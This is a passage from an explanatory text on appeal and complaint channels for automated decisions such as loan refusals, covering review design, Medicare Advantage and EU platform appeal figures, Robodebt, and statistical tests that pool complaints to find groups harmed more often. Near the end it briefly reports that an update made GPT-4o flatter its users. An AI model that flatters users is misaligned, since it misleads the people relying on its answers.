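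Ana then needs a way to submit her appeal or complaint, and each extra step will cause some people to give up. Facebook and Instagram users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Under commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026, Meta, which owns both platforms, has four months to cut this to two clicks and make moderation decisions easier to challenge.

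Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, recommends two channels in its voluntary *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). Customers can use a feedback channel to correct inaccurate data and a review channel to ask for another look at an important decision. If a fully automated decision may have a material effect, the PDPC considers it reasonable to offer human review. The lender would have to connect the two channels, because if a clerk corrects Ana's record but nobody scores her application again, she still won't have a loan.

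The lender also decides whether the reviewer may consider new evidence. Rereading the same file can reveal a misapplied rule, but Ana's reviewer would see the same missed payments again. If the lender accepts new evidence, it has to decide who must find it. It makes sense to give the task to whoever can do it more easily. Ana can hardly prove that she never had a certain credit card, but the lender can ask the card's issuer for the holder's date of birth.

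Suspending a decision during an appeal matters more when the decision takes something away, such as an account or a benefit, than when it refuses an application. Without suspension, a person can miss a rent payment before winning the appeal. Suspension does little for a refused loan applicant, although the lender could hold the interest rate it quoted. But if every appeal suspends the decision, some people will appeal only to gain time. An organisation could suspend decisions by default and make exceptions where delay would endanger others.

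The reviewer should have the authority to change the first decision and should not be the person who made or confirmed it. The lender must also choose whether the reviewer sees the champion's 22% estimate before reading the file, since a reviewer who starts from that number may look for reasons to confirm it. One solution is for the reviewer to record a provisional decision, then see the estimate and make a final one. This takes longer, but the reviewer may still notice something they missed when they see the estimate, and the lender can compare the two decisions across appeals to see how often the estimate changes reviewers' minds. The reviewer also needs a standard, such as approving anyone whom the champion scores at 10% or less on the corrected facts, because otherwise Ana's result may depend on who reviews her file.

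Without a deadline, a review can take so long that someone else buys the house Ana wanted. A very short deadline encourages reviewers to confirm refusals without checking them. The lender also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Automatic approval would give it a strong reason to finish on time, but each approved applicant with a 30% risk of default would cost it 200 dollars on average. Sending late cases to a senior officer is cheaper but puts less pressure on the lender.

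If Ana wins, her lender should do more than fix the loan decision. It should report the mistake to the credit bureau, because the next lender will see the same missed payments unless the bureau corrects its file. It should also look for other applicants whose records its software has mixed up. If she loses, she may be able to go to an outside reviewer. The main choices are whether the case goes there automatically, who pays, and whether the lender has to follow the reviewer's decision.

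### Experiments on perceived fairness

An appeal channel can correct errors and still seem unfair to the people who use it. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment on unfavourable content moderation decisions, in which participants had different forms of appeal or none. Compared with having no appeal, no form of appeal made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made participants feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, but also to automation, the system's inconsistency and moderation itself.

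In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested a loan scenario on 267 people. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when they could contest the decision. Explanations improved their view of the information they received, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

People seem to want a human reviewer when they appeal. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how, and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also considered a process fairer if it seemed more likely to end in their favour.

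These studies measure people's impressions, mostly of imagined decisions. A lender could score well on such a survey even if its reviewers listened carefully and then confirmed every refusal, so it needs to check separately whether they correct mistakes.

### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage is the part of the US Medicare programme that private insurers run, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The insurers require prior authorization for many treatments, meaning they must agree in advance to pay. The figures in this table come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The last two counts are calculated from KFF's percentages.

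| 2024 | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on requests | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data do not separate those decisions from the ones staff made, so the data are evidence about the appeal channel and not about any model. Appeal results also varied widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser plans appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while members of Centene plans won 95.5% of theirs.

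KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. These figures cover only the largest insurers, leave out urgent requests and weight each insurer by its number of members, so they do not show that insurers became stricter.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In two other programmes without this step, insurers overturned a smaller share of appealed denials than Medicare Advantage insurers did, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review may lead insurers to examine first appeals more closely. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because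 the programmes also differ in their members and the treatments they cover.

### Appeals against platform decisions in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to appeal to the platform and then to an outside body. In the first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not give the total number of decisions, so the share that users appealed is unknown.

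Eleven certified bodies now offer outside review. Users pay nothing, and the platform pays whether or not it wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this fee structure rewards handling more cases rather than deciding them well.

One of these bodies received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible. It took 65 days on average to decide a case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these outcomes:

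| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

A default decision means the platform did not supply the disputed content in time, usually 30 days, so the body found for the user without seeing it. Users won 88% of the time when these cases are counted, and 59% of the time when the body could examine the content. Only the 59% is evidence about the quality of the platforms' decisions. Defaults were especially common for suspended accounts, where the body received over 5,000 eligible disputes but could review the content in fewer than 150.

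The outside bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms, so a user may win a case and still not get the result they wanted. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures for User Rights, a Berlin body whose staff co-wrote the article. TikTok's handling of the disputed content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's did so in only about 13%. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of those against Meta. A channel's reversal rate should therefore be reported with the share of reversals that the organisation carried out.

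### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those affected by an organisation's decisions, so a high reversal rate does not show that most of the decisions are wrong. Suppose that 90 of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants appeal each month and 60 of them win, a reversal rate of 67%. Based on the appeals alone, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 2%, if every refusal that was not appealed was right, to 99%, if every one of them was wrong.

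The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives a range from 9% to 98% of denials. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that every reversal corrected an error. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked the right documents at first, so those denials could have been reasonable at the time.

To narrow the range, the lender can review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If it checks 300 of these 2,910 refusals and finds 15 mistakes, about 5% of the 2,910, or roughly 146, are wrong. Adding the 60 successful appeals gives about 206 wrong refusals out of 3,000, or 7%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure could be from about 4% to 9%. This estimate still leaves out mistaken approvals.

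The reversal rate is also a poor target for managers. If the lender introduced a long appeal form, the number of appeals might fall from 90 to 40, and 34 of those might succeed. The reversal rate would rise to 85%, although the lender's initial decisions had not changed and 26 fewer people would have their decisions corrected. A manager who wanted a low reversal rate could tell reviewers to reject more appeals.

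### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of making the person affected disprove an automated result. The government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. It used a fixed calculation, not a machine-learning model. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

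Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly figures. When the two did not match and the recipient did not explain the difference, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights. For example, a student might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and correctly report no income. The software would calculate an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits.

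To avoid a debt, people had to produce payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. The welfare agency had the legal power to get records from employers and had used it in earlier checks, but under Robodebt it left this to recipients. Some never saw the first letter, and others no longer had the documents. The agency treated their silence as confirmation of its calculation. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said that about 433,000 people had received unlawful demands totalling at least $1.76 billion.

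Appeals worked for some individuals. In several cases, tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to the next level, where a public ruling could have settled the question. The government cancelled or recalculated the debts of people who had won and kept using the same method on everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant decisions of this kind and making sure they reach an agency's senior lawyers.

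If Ana gives a plausible reason to doubt that the missed payments are hers, the lender should have to confirm that they are. If her appeal succeeds, the lender should also treat that as a reason to check other files.

### How complaints can reveal a pattern

A refused applicant cannot tell whether the lender made one mistake or refuses people like her too often. The lender, a regulator or a charity can look for such patterns by collecting many complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of all applicants.

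A larger share of complaints could mean that the group suffers more harm or that its members complain more readily. To separate the two, the researchers divide the number of complaints by the number of people harmed, both for the group and for all applicants. The relative risk, which is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then

relative risk = (share of complaints / share of applicants) / (group's complaints per harm / overall complaints per harm)

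Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and files at least 17.5% of complaints. Its members then complain at least 1.75 times as often as the average applicant. If they file at most 25% more complaints per harm than average, their relative risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, which means they suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant.

For example, a lender wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants and receives 200 complaints, or 0.4 per wrongful refusal. A group of 1,000 of these applicants makes 35 of the complaints. If the group makes at most 0.5 complaints per wrongful refusal, at least 70 of its members were wrongly refused. That is 7% of the group, compared with 5% of all applicants.

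### Testing after every complaint

A group can reach 17.5% of the first 200 complaints by luck, so the lender needs a test that allows for repeated looks. One of those that Dai and colleagues use is a betting test, like the anytime-valid ones for live split tests. The bettor starts with one dollar for each group and, after every complaint, multiplies that group's money by

1 + λ(X − βm)

X is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 if it does not, m is the group's share of applicants, and β is the degree of over-representation the lender is testing for. The stake λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each complaint changes the total. The software adjusts λ as complaints arrive.

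In the example, βm is 1.75 × 10% = 0.175. With a stake of 0.5, each complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.41, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.91. If the group's true share of complaints is 17.5%, these gains and losses cancel out on average. If its share is higher, the money tends to grow.

For a single group, the threshold for a 5% risk of a false alarm is 20 dollars, as before. If the lender tests 20 groups at once, each group's threshold must rise to 400 dollars to keep the same overall risk. Because the money grows by multiplication, the higher threshold takes only about twice as many complaints to reach. If a group's true share is 30%, the test needs about 75 complaints to reach 20 dollars and about 150 to reach 400.

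Small differences take much longer to detect. If the group's true share is 20%, the test needs nearly 3,000 complaints even with the best stake. A lender that receives 60 complaints a month would need about four years to collect that many, and it may replace its champion model more than once in that time.

### The vaccine and mortgage results

The strongest evidence for the test comes from real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues analysed the reports in the order a US government database received them in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest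 risk.

The test benefited somewhat from hindsight because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Individual case reports had raised suspicions in early 2021, so somebody might have run the test then, but the test alone would not have discovered the side effect.

The mortgage experiment used real loan decisions and simulated complaints. The researchers took about 183,000 refused applications from three of the largest US lenders in 2019 and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The lender may have had another good reason for such a refusal, so the results do not prove discrimination in any one case.

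The experiments covered three patterns of complaints: one where people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, one where everyone complained, and one where people with poor finances were the most likely to complain. This table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the complaints, with β set at 1.2.

| Who complains | Complaints before the first alarm | True relative risk of the flagged group |
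|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |

The test found groups that suffered more harm, even when most complaints came from people who had not suffered that harm. Raising β to 1.8 made the test much slower. It then needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints on average, and one run had raised no alarm after 40,000.

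A faster test was less reliable because it uses an approximation that is accurate only with many complaints. With β at 1.6 and most complaints coming from people with poor finances, it raised its first alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. These groups were over-represented among the complaints but suffered hardly more harm than the average applicant.

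### Groups that rarely complain

Inferring harm from complaints depends on the assumed limit on over-reporting, which was 25% in the example. The lender cannot check this limit from complaints alone and needs other evidence, such as a survey of refused applicants. It must also know each group's share of all applicants and record which group each complainant belongs to.

The basic test treats complaints as independent draws from a stable mix of people. A newspaper story or a campaign can break this assumption by prompting fifty similar complaints in a week. Campaigns do affect real channels; Appeals Centre Europe, for example, attributes its busiest month, March 2026, to strong engagement from user groups.

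A group that seldom complains can suffer a lot of harm without setting off an alarm. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and suffers harm at twice the average rate, but makes only a third as many complaints per harm as average. Its share of complaints is 10% × 2 / 3, or 6.7%, so it looks better off than average. People may stay silent because they don't speak the lender's language well, fear the consequences or don't expect an answer.

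Applicants who never complain can also cause a false alarm about another group. If half of all applicants never complain, a group that makes up 10% of applicants and complains normally will account for 20% of complaints, above the 17.5% threshold, even if everyone is harmed at the same rate. The false alarm occurs because this group makes twice as many complaints per harm as average, rather than the assumed 1.25 times as many.

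The random review of refusals that nobody appealed helps with both problems because it includes people who would never complain. The lender can review extra cases from small groups to get a useful number from each. Complaints are still valuable because they arrive unprompted and can describe a fault that no auditor thought to look for.

### From complaints to tests for the next challenger

Developers can use a pattern in the complaints to improve the next model only if someone collects the complaints and reports the pattern to them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reporting in a Dutch city that publishes a register of its algorithms. They studied software that applies fixed legal rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's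 office and civil society organisations took part.

A complaint about a decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city sends incident reports to the software's developer, but a participant could not tell whether these describe people's cases or only technical faults. In its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, the city said that it did not track error rates and called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". de Troya and colleagues conclude that the city may have handled complaints one at a time without pooling them. They did not prove that anyone was harmed, but without pooling complaints the city could not know whether errors were rare.

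Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a channel to close this gap. People report their experiences with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain findings lead to action agreed in advance. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, people noticed quickly because the replies were easy to share and often funny. A fault that affects only a few people and is dull to read about is unlikely to spread on social media, so it needs a formal channel.

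The lender can turn Ana's successful appeal into two tests. The developer first runs her original details through the software that matches applicants to credit records, to check that it no longer attaches the other person's missed payments. The developer then runs the challenger on her corrected file, to check that the score is 10% or less. The first test is necessary because even an excellent challenger would reject Ana if it were given the wrong record.

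A pattern across many complaints needs a different test. If people with foreign employers are over-represented among those complaining, the lender can have reviewers mark which refusals in a random sample from that group were wrong. It can then require the next challenger to refuse fewer of the wrongly refused applicants, without approving more of those the reviewers thought were rightly refused.

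A lender should not use successful appeals to decide which model is better overall, because the champion got every one of those cases wrong. If the lender collects 720 in a year, a challenger that approved half of them at random would appear to beat the champion by 360 cases to none. The lender can use these cases as a minimum standard and compare the models on a random sample of all refusals. It should also withhold some of the appeal cases from the developers to use as a fresh test.

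A successful appeal also does not show that the person will repay, so the lender must still label Ana's loan according to whether she repays it. The lender cannot weight labels from successful appeals the way it weights those from random approvals, because it does not know how likely each person was to appeal.

After promoting a challenger that passes, the lender can check whether the same kind of complaint becomes less common. It should repeat the random review at the same time, because people also complain less when they stop believing that anyone reads their complaints.
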